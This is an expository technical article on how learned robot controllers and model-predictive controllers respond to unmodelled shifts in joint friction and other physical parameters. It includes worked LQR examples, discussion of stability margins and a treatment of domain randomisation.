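# Learned and Model-Predictive Controllers Under Unmodelled Changes in Joint Friction and Other Physical Parameters

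## The two kinds of controller and what a parameter shift is

A controller is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. The machine that receives the commands, physical or simulated, is called the plant. Two ways of building controllers are common in robotics. Reinforcement learning trains the controller by trial and error on a simulated plant, adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses equations describing the plant to search for the best next commands while the machine runs.

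Both kinds of controller depend on numbers that describe the plant, such as how heavy its parts are, how strongly its motors respond, and how much friction its joints have. The nominal model is the set of equations and values that the designer started from. It goes out of date when grease thins in a warming gearbox, bearings wear, or a gripper picks up a load that is not in the model. A parameter shift is a lasting difference between a physical parameter and its nominal value. The shift is unmodelled if the controller was given no information about it and was not built or trained to allow for it.

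### One joint as the example

Picture one motor turning one link through a gearbox, with the axis vertical so that gravity drops out. The state is the angle $\theta$ and the angular velocity $v$. The action is the motor torque $\tau$. A cost puts a number on bad behaviour, here the squared distance from a target angle $\theta^*$ plus charges for speed and effort:

$$\ell = q(\theta-\theta^*)^2 + r v^2 + s\tau^2.$$

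Reinforcement learning usually works with a reward, which can be the cost with its sign flipped. The controller with the greatest total reward then also has the least total cost.

The joint obeys Newton's law for rotation:

$$J\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \tau - b\,v - c\,\operatorname{sign}(v).$$

$J$ is the inertia. The term $bv$ is viscous friction, which grows in proportion to speed. The term $c\,\operatorname{sign}(v)$ is Coulomb friction, which has a constant size and always opposes the motion. For illustration, if $b = 0.5$ newton-metre-seconds per radian and $c = 1$ newton-metre, turning steadily at 10 radians per second takes 6 newton-metres of torque, 5 of them to overcome viscous friction. Turning steadily at 0.1 radians per second takes 1.05 newton-metres, nearly all of it to overcome Coulomb friction. A change in $b$ therefore matters most in fast motion, and a change in $c$ matters most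 in slow, precise motion.

Because $\operatorname{sign}(0)$ is zero, the Coulomb term gives no friction for a joint at rest, so the slightest torque would move it, whereas real joints stick. *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by using $b|v| + c$ as the maximum friction torque. At each simulation step of length $\Delta t$, the method computes the torque that would stop the joint by the next step, $-(Jv/\Delta t + \tau)$, and applies as much of it as that maximum allows. With $c = 1$ newton-metre, a resting joint under 0.7 newton-metres of motor torque stays still because friction supplies an opposing 0.7, but under 1.2 newton-metres it starts to turn.

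This holding friction is called stiction. It is often larger than the friction in a moving joint, and the drop from one to the other as speed rises is called the Stribeck effect. Friction also increases with load, because the load presses the gear teeth together harder. The most detailed friction model that Duclusaud and colleagues fit has eleven parameters, compared with two in the equation above.

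### Training a policy

A policy is a fixed rule from observations to actions, now usually a neural network. To train one for the joint, the program feeds $\theta$ and $v$ to the network, which outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution over torques. The program draws a torque from that distribution, the simulator moves the joint forward one step, and the program computes a reward for the step. A run of such steps is a rollout. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

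The algorithm then updates the policy using a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return from each state. It adjusts the policy's weights to make a torque more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to a lower one. It then collects new rollouts with the updated policy and repeats the process.

The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is designed to limit how much each update changes the policy. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes PPO as the de facto standard for training policies in simulation for transfer to real robots, largely because it scales easily to many robots simulated in parallel. Current simulators run thousands at once.

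In the simplest case, a learned controller stops learning once it is running on the real machine. Each control step is one pass through the network, and the motor often receives the mean of the torque distribution instead of a random sample from it. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lecture notes from Yonsei University, describes the method as shifting computation from control time to training time.

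The simulator uses the friction coefficients $b$ and $c$ at every step of training, so the learned weights suit a joint with that much friction. The trained network does not store either coefficient as a separate value, so an engineer cannot edit them directly. Some training runs vary physical values from one simulation to the next, which is called domain randomisation. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), for example, varied the mass and part lengths of the simulated robots and the friction and slope of the terrain.

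### One cycle of predictive control

An MPC controller keeps $b$ and $c$ in plain view. At the start of a cycle it measures or estimates the present angle $\hat\theta$ and velocity $\hat v$. From there it solves an optimisation problem over the next $N$ torques:

$$\min_{\tau_0,\dots,\tau_{N-1}} \; \Phi(\theta_N, v_N) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left[q(\theta_i-\theta^*)^2 + r v_i^2 + s\tau_i^2\right]$$

subject to

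$$\theta_0=\hat\theta,\quad v_0=\hat v,\quad \theta_{i+1}=\theta_i+h v_i,$$

$$v_{i+1}=v_i+\frac{h}{J}\left(\tau_i-b v_i-c\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\right),\quad |\tau_i|\le\tau_{\max}.$$

Here $h$ is the sampling interval, $N$ is the length of the horizon in steps, and $\Phi$ is a terminal cost that accounts for what happens after the horizon ends. The controller sends only $\tau_0$ to the motor. One interval later it takes a new measurement, shifts the horizon forward and solves the problem again. The other torques in the old plan were predictions, and the new plan may have different values for them.

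The horizon has to be long enough to include the consequences of the first action. With Lee's figures, a cart rolling at 1 metre per second that can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the wall enters the plan only when 0.15 metres remain, the cart will hit it however often the controller replans.

Many solvers for such problems use derivatives, but $\operatorname{sign}(v)$ jumps at zero, so it is often replaced by a steep but smooth curve such as the hyperbolic tangent. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026) do this in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, in a friction formula meant for correcting a robot's errors. The smooth curve is zero at zero speed, so the model leaves out stiction, and a modelled joint under light torque creeps where the real joint would stick.

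Lee points out that MPC, like a learned policy, maps states to actions, but it computes the map only at the states the machine visits. The difference that matters for a parameter shift is that MPC uses the nominal parameter values in an equation at every step, whereas a learned policy reflects them through their influence on its weights.

### Why friction moves

For *Dynamic and Friction Parameters of an Industrial Robot* (2021), researchers at the University of Brescia and Italy's National Research Council warmed up two small six-joint arms of the same model on four different days each. Every run began in the morning after at least eight hours of rest and lasted about two hours. In the example they plot, with the third joint moving at 60% of its top speed, friction torque from a cold start could be 70% higher than its final steady value. The parameter estimates levelled off after roughly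 an hour and a half. Estimates of mass and inertia also drifted slightly during the warm-up, which the researchers attributed to the imperfect friction model, since heating a link does not change its mass.

Friction in larger gearboxes also depends on temperature. Bauer and colleagues studied a gearbox of the size used in the base joint of a heavy-payload robot, and cite an earlier finding that a 50 kelvin difference changes friction parameters by 40 to 60%. The grease in their gearbox thins as it gets hotter and as it is sheared faster. They also note that standard industrial robots have no gearbox temperature sensor, so their controllers have no direct measurement of the temperature that is changing the friction.

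Wear develops over months and years. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), a stress test of neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, simulates worn gears and bearings by increasing friction, backlash (free play between gear teeth) and flexing by different amounts across the joints. It also simulates degraded lubrication by adding friction. Real wear seldom changes friction alone, so an experiment that varies only $b$ is simpler than real conditions.

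Identifying the cause of a friction change is a separate problem. Bittencourt's thesis *Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots* (2014) shows that friction data from dedicated experiments can reveal wear even when temperature and load vary widely. Yet Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics*, found the effects of wear and load on friction similar enough to use load as a reference for the severity of wear. A maintenance engineer needs to know the cause, but a controller mostly needs the current values of $b$ and $c$. The cause does give some indication of how long the change will last.

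### Pushes, noise and delay

A robot can miss its predicted motion for reasons that have nothing to do with a parameter shift. Lee writes the general case as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + w_k, \qquad y_k = g(x_k) + n_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action, $y_k$ the sensor reading, $w_k$ whatever the model $f$ got wrong about the motion, and $n_k$ the measurement noise. Someone who bumps the robot makes $w_k$ large for a few steps, after which it returns to zero. If the joint's viscous friction has risen by $\Delta b$, then the error in velocity is

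$$w_k = -\frac{h}{J}\,\Delta b\,v_k.$$

The effect of a rise in viscous friction is present whenever the joint moves, opposes the motion, and doubles when the speed doubles. A rise $\Delta c$ in Coulomb friction gives the term $-(h/J)\,\Delta c\,\operatorname{sign}(v_k)$ while the joint slides, and the size of this term does not depend on speed. These regular patterns make a shift learnable from data, unlike a random shove.

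Sensor noise makes the reading wrong while the plant still moves as the model predicts. Delay makes the correct torque arrive late. These effects can look similar in the data the controller receives, and Lee warns that a large gap between predicted and measured state may come from a poor model, an unreliable estimator or wrong timing.

Whether a change counts as "lasting" depends on the length of the task. If a joint takes an hour to warm up, its friction is effectively constant during a movement of a few seconds, and the shift is the difference in friction between morning and noon. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* distinguishes the effects of heat, which grow steadily over an episode, from the fault in a worn joint, which stays the same throughout.

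### A wrong number or a missing term

Suppose the designer wrote the full joint equation with $b = 0.5$, but the cold joint has $b = 0.8$. This is a parametric error, because the equation has the right form but one wrong value. If the designer had left out viscous friction altogether, the error would be structural, because the equation would be missing a term.

Friction can be a parametric or a structural change, depending on whether the model has a term for it. Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking model-free and model-based optimal control*, made this distinction for viscous friction in the hinge of a pendulum mounted on a cart. The pendulum moves the same way in both cases, and the two models make the same predictions if the one with the friction term starts with $b = 0$. But only that model can be corrected by changing $b$. Fitting the other model to data will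 shift the error into its remaining parameters, for instance by raising $J$ to account for sluggish acceleration. The creeping inertia estimates in Brescia are a mild case of this.

Koryakovskiy and colleagues add that, in the parametric case, it must be possible to estimate the value from measurements. For example, no estimator can determine a joint's viscous friction if the joint never moves.

Duclusaud and colleagues report that MuJoCo and Isaac Gym, two physics engines widely used to train policies, implement only the Coulomb and viscous terms. They found that their extended models reproduced the motion of real servo motors and two-joint arms markedly better. They expect the omission to matter most when the motors correct position errors only gently, a common setting in reinforcement learning. A policy trained in such a simulator therefore encounters some structural error on a real joint,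 even if someone has fitted $b$ and $c$ as well as the formula permits.

### Frozen and adaptive controllers

Koryakovskiy and colleagues also distinguish between frozen and adaptive controllers. A frozen controller keeps its parameters and does not estimate the changed physical parameter, while an adaptive controller changes its behaviour at deployment. In their experiment, adaptive MPC estimates the friction coefficient from a recent window of measurements (moving-horizon estimation), and the adaptive learner gets 5% more training on the altered plant.

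A frozen controller still responds to feedback. A frozen policy reacts to every new angle and velocity, and a frozen MPC controller replans from them. If friction is higher than in the model, the joint lags, the next measurement shows the lag, and the next torque partly makes up for it. But feedback does not change the model, so the next prediction uses the same wrong $b$ and misses in the same direction.

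A network with fixed weights still counts as adaptive if it receives a recent history of observations and actions and has learned to respond differently when the joint has been lagging. Lee's account of the state explains why this history can help. The state should contain everything from the past that is relevant to the future, and for a joint with unknown friction, angle and velocity are not enough. Lee suggests adding variables such as actuator temperature, and mentions a short history as a common approximation.

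Regret measures how much a parameter shift hurts a controller's performance. It is the controller's cost minus the cost of the optimal controller for the actual plant. Raw cost is a less suitable measure because high friction may raise the cost for any controller. A robustness curve plots cost or success rate against the size of the shift, and regret can be plotted the same way. Two controllers' curves can cross, so the best controller at the nominal value may not be the best far from it.

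There is little doubt that a parameter shift can seriously degrade a controller's performance. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) reports that controllers trained for healthy joints lost a substantial part of their performance when the joints degraded, and that a policy given information about each joint's health outperformed one only trained on the same range of faults. Comparisons between learning and MPC are harder to interpret because they have often tested a frozen controller of one kind against an adaptive or better-informed controller of the other. It is still unclear which kind loses less performance as friction and other parameters move away from their nominal values, and how much of the difference remains when both have the same information and are tuned with equal care.

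## What changed friction does to a controller optimised for the old value

Todorov's slides, *Robustness of model-based control*, present training a policy and running MPC as alternative uses of one nominal physics model. On one class of problem, both methods give the same control law and therefore identical torques, so a parameter shift harms them equally. They can differ in robustness only on problems outside that class.

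In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, the next state is $Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the action, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. The cost is quadratic in $x$ and $u$, and the plant never reaches a limit on torque, speed or angle. The best action is then $u = -Kx$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix of gains.

### Why the two start level

Take the joint from the previous section and ask only that it come to rest, at any angle. With viscous friction alone, one control step changes its speed to

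$$v^+ = a v + u, \qquad a = 1 - \frac{hb}{J},$$

where $u = h\tau/J$ is the change in speed due to the motor. Let the cost per step be $v^2 + u^2$, and let $a = 0.9$, so that friction removes a tenth of the speed at every step.

The lowest total cost from speed $v$ has the form $Pv^2$ for some number $P$. That number must satisfy

$$Pv^2 = \min_u \left[v^2 + u^2 + P(av+u)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -Kv$ with $K = aP/(1+P)$. Substituting this into the equation gives $P^2 - a^2P - 1 = 0$. For $a = 0.9$, the positive solution is $P = 1.484$, so $K = 0.538$. With several state variables, $P$ becomes a matrix, and the corresponding equation is the Riccati equation.

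An MPC controller with a one-step horizon and terminal cost $Pv^2$ solves the minimisation above, so it commands $-0.538v$. A longer horizon gives the same command, because Lee shows that unconstrained MPC with the Riccati terminal cost reproduces the LQR law for any horizon of at least one step.

A learner reaches the same number by a different path. Suppose the policy is $u = -Kv$ and training adjusts $K$. From a starting speed of 1, any gain that stabilises the joint has total cost

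$$P_K = \frac{1+K^2}{1-(a-K)^2}.$$

The slope of this cost is zero only at the optimal gain. In higher dimensions the cost is not convex, so it was unclear whether training would find the optimum. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that it does, even when the learner has only simulated trajectories and no access to $A$ and $B$. The proof requires an initial policy that already stabilises the plant and starting states varied enough to cover every direction of the state space.

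A fully converged policy therefore encodes 0.538 in its weights, while the MPC controller recomputes it at every step. If friction changes and neither controller adapts, the two joints move identically.

### Tripled friction while stopping

If friction triples, $a$ falls to 0.7. The frozen gain stays at 0.538, but the best gain is now 0.392. The formula for $P_K$ gives the cost of keeping the old gain. The table also includes doubled friction and zero friction.

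| Viscous friction | $a$ | Cost with frozen $K = 0.538$ | Lowest possible cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.640 | 1.618 | 1.3% |
| Nominal | 0.9 | 1.484 | 1.484 | 0 |
| Doubled | 0.8 | 1.384 | 1.370 | 1.1% |
| Tripled | 0.7 | 1.324 | 1.275 | 3.9% |

A threefold error in the friction coefficient raises the control cost by only about 4%. The cost is flat near its minimum, so a slightly wrong gain adds almost nothing, and the increase then grows roughly with the square of the error. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that, for linear-quadratic problems in general, a controller designed as if a wrong model were true loses an amount proportional to the squared parameter error. This result holds only for errors below a limit that depends on the plant. Mania and colleagues note that a design which allows for model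 error keeps its guarantee of stability at much larger errors.

As friction rises, the frozen controller's raw cost falls from 1.484 to 1.324 because friction does some of the braking, but its regret rises from zero to 0.049. Someone who plotted only raw cost would conclude that the shift had helped.

### What breaks the equality

Real controllers depart from the LQR ideal, and each departure changes the gain that a frozen controller carries into the shift.

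Without a terminal cost, the controller's gain depends on the planning horizon. A one-step planner lets the joint coast because braking brings no benefit within that step. Two steps give a gain of 0.45, three give 0.526 and four give 0.536. Lee works through the same one-step failure on a plant with $a > 1$, whose state grows without control. The one-step planner leaves that plant unstable however often it replans.

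Discounting has a similar effect on the learner. For this joint, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ lowers the optimal gain to 0.535, and $\gamma = 0.9$ lowers it to 0.511. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which the optimal discounted controller is unstable for $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12. Robot learning normally uses far higher values, and the controller is certain to be stable once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

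These small differences can mislead an experimenter. The two-step planner, with its gain of 0.45, is 1.6% worse than optimal at nominal friction. At tripled friction it is only 0.6% worse, against 3.9% for the correctly optimised controller, because it brakes too gently for nominal friction and a joint with more friction happens to need gentler braking. A test of that planner against a converged policy would therefore make MPC look like the more robust method.

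A neural network adds approximation error, because it matches $-Kx$ only roughly and only in the region its training rollouts covered. Todorov recommends varied initial states to avoid this kind of overfitting. Changed friction can take the joint through combinations of angle and speed that were rare in training, where the network's output may be far from the optimal law for either value of $b$.

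The linear law no longer holds under constraints. When the motor reaches its torque limit, the best action depends on what the joint can still do later. An MPC controller recalculates that action from its model, while a policy must have already learned it. Lee points out that clipping an unconstrained command afterwards is a poor substitute, because the clipped torque produces a different motion from the planned one. Increased friction can itself push the motor to its limit, since a joint that needed 1 newton-metre to hold its speed may now need 2.

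Delay in applying the torque also affects how the joint responds. This delay may differ between the controllers because solving an optimisation problem generally takes longer than one pass through a small network. Without delay, the nominal joint keeps 36% of its speed after each step. If the torque arrives one step late, the joint oscillates, and the oscillation keeps 73% of its amplitude after each step.

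In principle the equality extends well beyond linear plants. Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros (2022), in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control*, show that finite-horizon MPC with the right stage and terminal costs can reproduce the optimal policy of a general decision problem, even if its model is inexact. They suggest using reinforcement learning to tune those costs. But costs tuned to compensate for a model's errors will be out of date when the plant's friction changes. Koryakovskiy and colleagues found that frozen controllers of both kinds degraded in much the same way on the cart-pendulum, which is nonlinear.

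### Holding a speed and reaching an angle

Viscous friction vanishes at zero speed, so a controller with the wrong $b$ still brings the joint to rest, although it brakes a little too hard or too gently. The error matters more when the controller has to hold a constant speed, because friction acts the whole time.

Suppose the controller applies

$$\tau = b_0 v_{\text{ref}} + K(v_{\text{ref}} - v).$$

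The first term is the torque that the nominal model predicts for the reference speed $v_{\text{ref}}$. The second is feedback. An MPC controller can arrive at this law through its model, and a policy that observes $v_{\text{ref}}$ can learn it. Let $b_0 = 0.1$ and $K = 0.4$, both in newton-metre-seconds per radian, and let the true coefficient be $b = 0.2$. The joint stops accelerating when the motor torque equals the friction torque $bv$, which gives

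$$\frac{v}{v_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{b_0+K}{b+K} = \frac{0.5}{0.6} = 0.833.$$

The joint settles 16.7% below the target speed. Replanning with the same $b_0$ does not help, but adding an estimate of the unexplained torque can remove the error. Raising the gain from 0.4 to 4 would cut the shortfall to 2.4%, but high gains are risky when there is delay.

Coulomb friction leaves an error even in a task that ends at rest. Suppose a controller drives the joint towards a target angle with 20 newton-metres of torque per radian of error, and Coulomb friction is 0.5 newton-metres. Near the target the motor torque falls below what friction can resist, and the joint sticks. This can happen anywhere within

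$$\frac{0.5}{20} = 0.025 \text{ radians}$$

of the target. That is about 1.4 degrees, or 25 millimetres at the end of a one-metre arm. If static friction exceeds the sliding value, the band is wider.

Adding a torque to cancel the friction requires knowing how much friction there is. Putra, Nijmeijer and van de Wouw (2007) analysed this kind of compensation for friction models with static, Coulomb, viscous and Stribeck terms. They proved that compensating too little leaves a steady error. Compensating too much can produce a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither dies out nor grows.

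An energy balance explains the limit cycle. Suppose the controller cancels 0.5 newton-metres of Coulomb friction but the true value has fallen to 0.3. The surplus 0.2 newton-metres pushes the joint in whichever direction it is moving, adding $0.2|v|$ watts, where $v$ is the joint velocity in radians per second. Remaining damping of 0.4 newton-metre-seconds per radian removes $0.4v^2$ watts. Below 0.5 radians per second the surplus adds more energy than damping removes, so a lightly damped joint can keep swinging around its target.

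Putra and Nijmeijer observed limit cycles on a real rotating arm whose friction compensation relied on an estimated velocity. Larger controller and observer gains eliminated the oscillation but caused a steady-state error.

### Which tasks suffer, and in which direction

Viscous friction turns mechanical energy into heat at the rate $bv^2$, so over a whole movement it removes

$$E = \int b v^2\,dt.$$

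Friction helps a joint stop by removing some of the kinetic energy that the motor would otherwise have to remove. If the joint has to hold 10 radians per second, friction only adds to the motor's work, and a rise in $b$ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the power needed to overcome it from 10 to 20 watts.

Swing-up, the task of bringing a hanging pendulum upright, is more sensitive to friction because energy has to build up over several swings. Suppose a motor limited to 0.5 newton-metres drives a 1-kilogram mass on a light half-metre rod. Gravity exerts up to 4.9 newton-metres, so the motor cannot lift the mass directly and must pump it back and forth. With $b = 0.05$ this works, because even on a swing covering almost a full circle, the motor can supply 3.1 joules while friction removes about 1.8. With $b = 0.15$, by a rough energy balance, friction removes all the energy the motor can supply once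 the swings reach a little under 60 degrees either side. No controller can then bring this pendulum upright, even if it knows the friction exactly, so a fall in success rate on such a task would reflect a limit of the motor.

A drop in friction can also be a danger, because it can make a machine overshoot or oscillate, whereas more friction usually makes it sluggish. If the true $b$ in the speed-holding example drops to zero, the joint runs 25% too fast. Compensation that was correct for the old friction becomes excessive and causes the limit cycles just described.

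The worst case is a controller that depends on the joint's own friction for damping. Consider one that applies 20 newton-metres per radian of position error, has no velocity term, and acts on angles that are 10 milliseconds old. The old angle makes the motor push slightly too long in the direction of motion. For slow oscillations this has the effect of negative damping, equal to the gain times the delay:

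$$20 \times 0.01 = 0.2 \text{ newton-metre-seconds per radian}.$$

A joint with $b = 0.3$ has damping to spare and settles. If $b$ falls to 0.1, the oscillation grows until something limits it.

Joint friction falls during normal operation because the grease warms up and thins. Bauer and colleagues model the heat entering the lubricant as friction torque times speed, which for viscous friction is the same $bv^2$. When they ran an unloaded gearbox at constant speed, the grease warmed from about 20 °C to 50 °C. If a controller is tuned on a cold joint, friction will therefore drop below the value it was tuned for as the joint warms up.

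### Stability margins, and how an estimator removes them

Control engineers use stability margins to measure how close a control loop is to this kind of instability. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the motor's response can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how far delay or another effect can shift a sinusoidal signal in its cycle before the loop becomes unstable.

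Full-state LQR has generous margins in continuous time. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) restates the classical result: the response can be anything above half its nominal strength, with no upper limit, or the phase can shift by up to 60 degrees either way. The proof for one motor rests on an inequality due to Kalman. Let $L(i\omega)$ be the complex number by which one trip around the feedback loop multiplies a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. Trouble starts when it equals $-1$, and for an LQR controller

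$$|1+L(i\omega)| \ge 1,$$

so $L$ always stays at least 1 away from $-1$. On the real axis this rules out every value between $-2$ and 0. Multiplying $L$ by any factor above one half therefore cannot bring it to $-1$. And a number of size 1 that lies at least 1 away from $-1$ must be at least 60 degrees around the circle from it.

If a controller applies a torque $-k\theta - Dv$ to a single joint with viscous friction coefficient $b$, and its measurements are exact and immediate, the joint is stable whenever $k$ and $b + D$ are positive. Friction can therefore fall to zero without destabilising the joint, as long as the controller supplies its own damping $D$.

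Digital control weakens the guarantee. The stopping joint from the first example becomes unstable if the motor responds with more than 3.5 times its nominal strength, because each correction then overshoots by more than the original error. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time plant on which the upper gain margin of full-state LQR vanishes as the penalty on control effort goes to zero. Faster sampling brings the margins back towards their continuous-time values.

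The loss is more serious when the controller cannot measure the whole state. Many robots, for example, measure joint angle and calculate velocity from it. The standard optimal design for a linear plant with Gaussian noise is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which applies the LQR gain to a state estimate from a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next state with the nominal model and corrects the prediction using the latest measurement.

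John Doyle showed in 1978 that this combination of filter and controller has no guaranteed stability margins. The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through his counterexample. The plant has two state variables, both unstable without control, and a sensor that measures only the first. If the motor is slightly stronger than modelled, the filter mispredicts the effect of every command. The controller then acts on the wrong estimate, and its action contributes to the next misprediction.

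Doyle's formula shows how close to instability this can get. Let $q$ be the weight on state error relative to control effort, and $\sigma$ the assumed strength of the random disturbances. The loop can be stable only if the factor on the motor's response is below

$$1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 1$, a motor 5.6% stronger than the model destabilises the plant. With both at 10,000, 0.01% is enough. The designs with the tightest control are the most fragile. This fits the first remedy on Todorov's list for a controller that fails on the real robot, which is to make it less aggressive.

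The controller's design is more to blame than the plant. A technical note, *doyle counterexample*, gives gain margins of 0.92 to 1.06 for the LQG controller at $q = \sigma = 1$, but 0.47 to infinity for LQR with the full state. An ordinary PID controller, which responds to the error, its integral and its rate of change, had margins of 0.33 to infinity on the same problem.

Learning the controller does not avoid the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, converted Doyle's plant to discrete time and searched for a policy with four adjustable parameters, using gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. For speed, they calculated the expected reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from rollouts. The best policy's expected reward was about 8% worse than the LQG optimum. Its gain margins were 0.963 to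 1.011, compared with 0.980 to 1.0007 for LQG. The policy was slightly less fragile, but a motor just over 1% too strong would still have destabilised it. Both methods optimised the same objective, which did not reward tolerance of a different plant.

Doyle's example is contrived, and Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues acknowledge that their version is too. They also construct a plant that is stable without control and has similar sensitivity, so the fragility does not depend on the plant being unstable. In both cases the loss grows with the square of a small parameter error, as in the stopping example, but the multiplier can be very large. Making the control penalty and the sensor noise both 100 times smaller makes the multiplier about 1,000 times larger. Their lower bound on the loss applies to any method that turns a fixed set of recorded data into a linear controller, including methods whose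 controllers use past observations.

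## How policies trained in simulation degrade, and what varied training changes

A change in friction can take a robot into states that were rare in training, where a neural network's output is unreliable. The robot may reach these states through many small errors.

### From a small error to a fall

Changed friction first alters the motion slightly. In the stopping joint with nominal friction, the trained command cuts the speed from 1 to 0.36 in one step. With tripled friction, the same command cuts it to 0.16. The policy then computes its next torque from a speed that the simulated joint would not have had at that moment.

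Let $e_k$ be the gap at step $k$ between the robot's state and the state that the same policy would have reached in its training simulator. To a first approximation,

$$e_{k+1} = \rho\, e_k + d,$$

where $d$ is the error that the changed friction adds at each step, and $\rho$ is the factor by which policy and plant together shrink or enlarge an existing gap. With $d = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the gap levels off at 0.1. With $\rho = 1.05$ it passes 2 after 50 steps, which is one second at 50 commands per second.

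Training tends to push $\rho$ below 1 near the states in its rollouts, because deviations that grow there usually reduce the reward, but it has no such effect elsewhere. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, so the torque far from the training data continues along the slope of the last piece, which may be too steep, too shallow or of the wrong sign. The output of a network of hyperbolic-tangent units levels off, so beyond some point a larger error produces no more torque. A balancing robot can therefore stay upright for a while despite a friction error, then drift to a state where $\rho$ exceeds 1 and fall suddenly, even though its friction has been the same since the first step.

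### Fitting the simulator too closely

A policy can also fail because it learned to gain reward in ways that depend on the simulator's particular parameter values. In *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues trained policies to push a cylinder after a moving target with three small robot arms. The real cylinder weighed 0.34 kilograms. Its average distance from the target was 2.33 centimetres under a policy trained with that mass and 3.4 centimetres under one trained with 0.4 kilograms. The target spiralled outwards and then followed a circle of 4 centimetres radius, so leaving the cylinder at the centre would have given an error of roughly 3.4 centimetres.

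Lowrey and colleagues presume that the second policy had over-fitted to the wrong mass. When they restarted the simulator from states recorded on the hardware and ran each policy for a tenth of a second, only the policy trained with the correct mass moved much as it had on the real arms. Both policies were linear maps from 36 sensor readings to 9 motor torques, so this kind of over-fitting does not require a deep network.

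A policy can also over-fit to errors in the physics engine. *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, Treede's master's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, simulated a ball rolling on a plate. On a level plate the ball should slow at a constant rate, but with some settings in the Bullet engine its deceleration jumped between 1.25 metres per second squared and zero, as if the rolling friction were switching on and off. A policy trained in Bullet could have come to depend on these frictionless moments, which do not occur with a real ball. Treede ran the remaining experiments in a different engine, Vortex.

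A simulator learned from data has the same weakness. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a neural model of a robot's dynamics predicts stable walking for a policy that fails catastrophically in the physics simulator. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, by Liu, Neary and colleagues, compares methods that combine a little data from the target environment with a lot from a cruder one. When the crude data were misleading, the methods that relied on them most heavily failed much more severely than the one that used them only to reduce the noise in its training updates.

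### One reading, two different joints

A joint's current angle and speed do not indicate its friction, so a policy that receives only these measurements has to respond the same way to a cold joint and a warm one. For the stopping joint, the best gain falls from 0.618 without friction to 0.392 with tripled friction.

Sometimes no fixed gain on the current state can stabilise every possible plant. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or $-1.1$. The command $u_t = kx_t$ stabilises the plant only if $|a+k| < 1$, and no $k$ satisfies this for both values of $a$. But $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous state, stabilises both plants. Since $x_{t-1}$ is roughly $x_t/a$, this command is roughly $-(0.21/a)\,x_t$, which has the right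 sign for either value of $a$.

Friction is a milder case, because extra friction slows a joint without reversing its response. One gain kept the stopping joint stable at every friction level in the previous section, at a cost of a few per cent. Mass and length are harder. Fujinami and colleagues sampled ten linearised inverted pendulums with mass and length each drawn from 0.5 to 5, and the training cost fell substantially only once the controller used the last five states. (Policies with longer memories can work as adaptive controllers, which a later section covers.)

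### Training on a range of parameters

Domain randomisation replaces the single simulated plant with a distribution of them. If $\xi$ stands for the physical parameters and $p$ for the distribution that the engineer has chosen, the aim is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi,\xi\right]\right].$$

The inner average is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on one plant, and the outer average is taken over plants. In practice, the program draws a new $\xi$ at the start of each episode, sets the simulator's friction, masses and motor constants to match, and runs the policy without including these values in its input. It then pools the rollouts from all the simulated robots for an ordinary policy update, usually with PPO.

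If training on the stopping joint draws zero, nominal, doubled and tripled friction equally often, the gain with the lowest average cost is 0.517, compared with 0.538 for training at nominal friction alone. At tripled friction, the loss relative to the best possible controller falls from 3.9% to 2.9%, but it rises from 1.3% to 2.2% without friction and from zero to 0.1% at nominal friction. The average cost falls by less than 0.1%, so varied training barely helps on this joint. It helps much more where a policy trained on one value would fail outright at another, because failures dominate the average cost.

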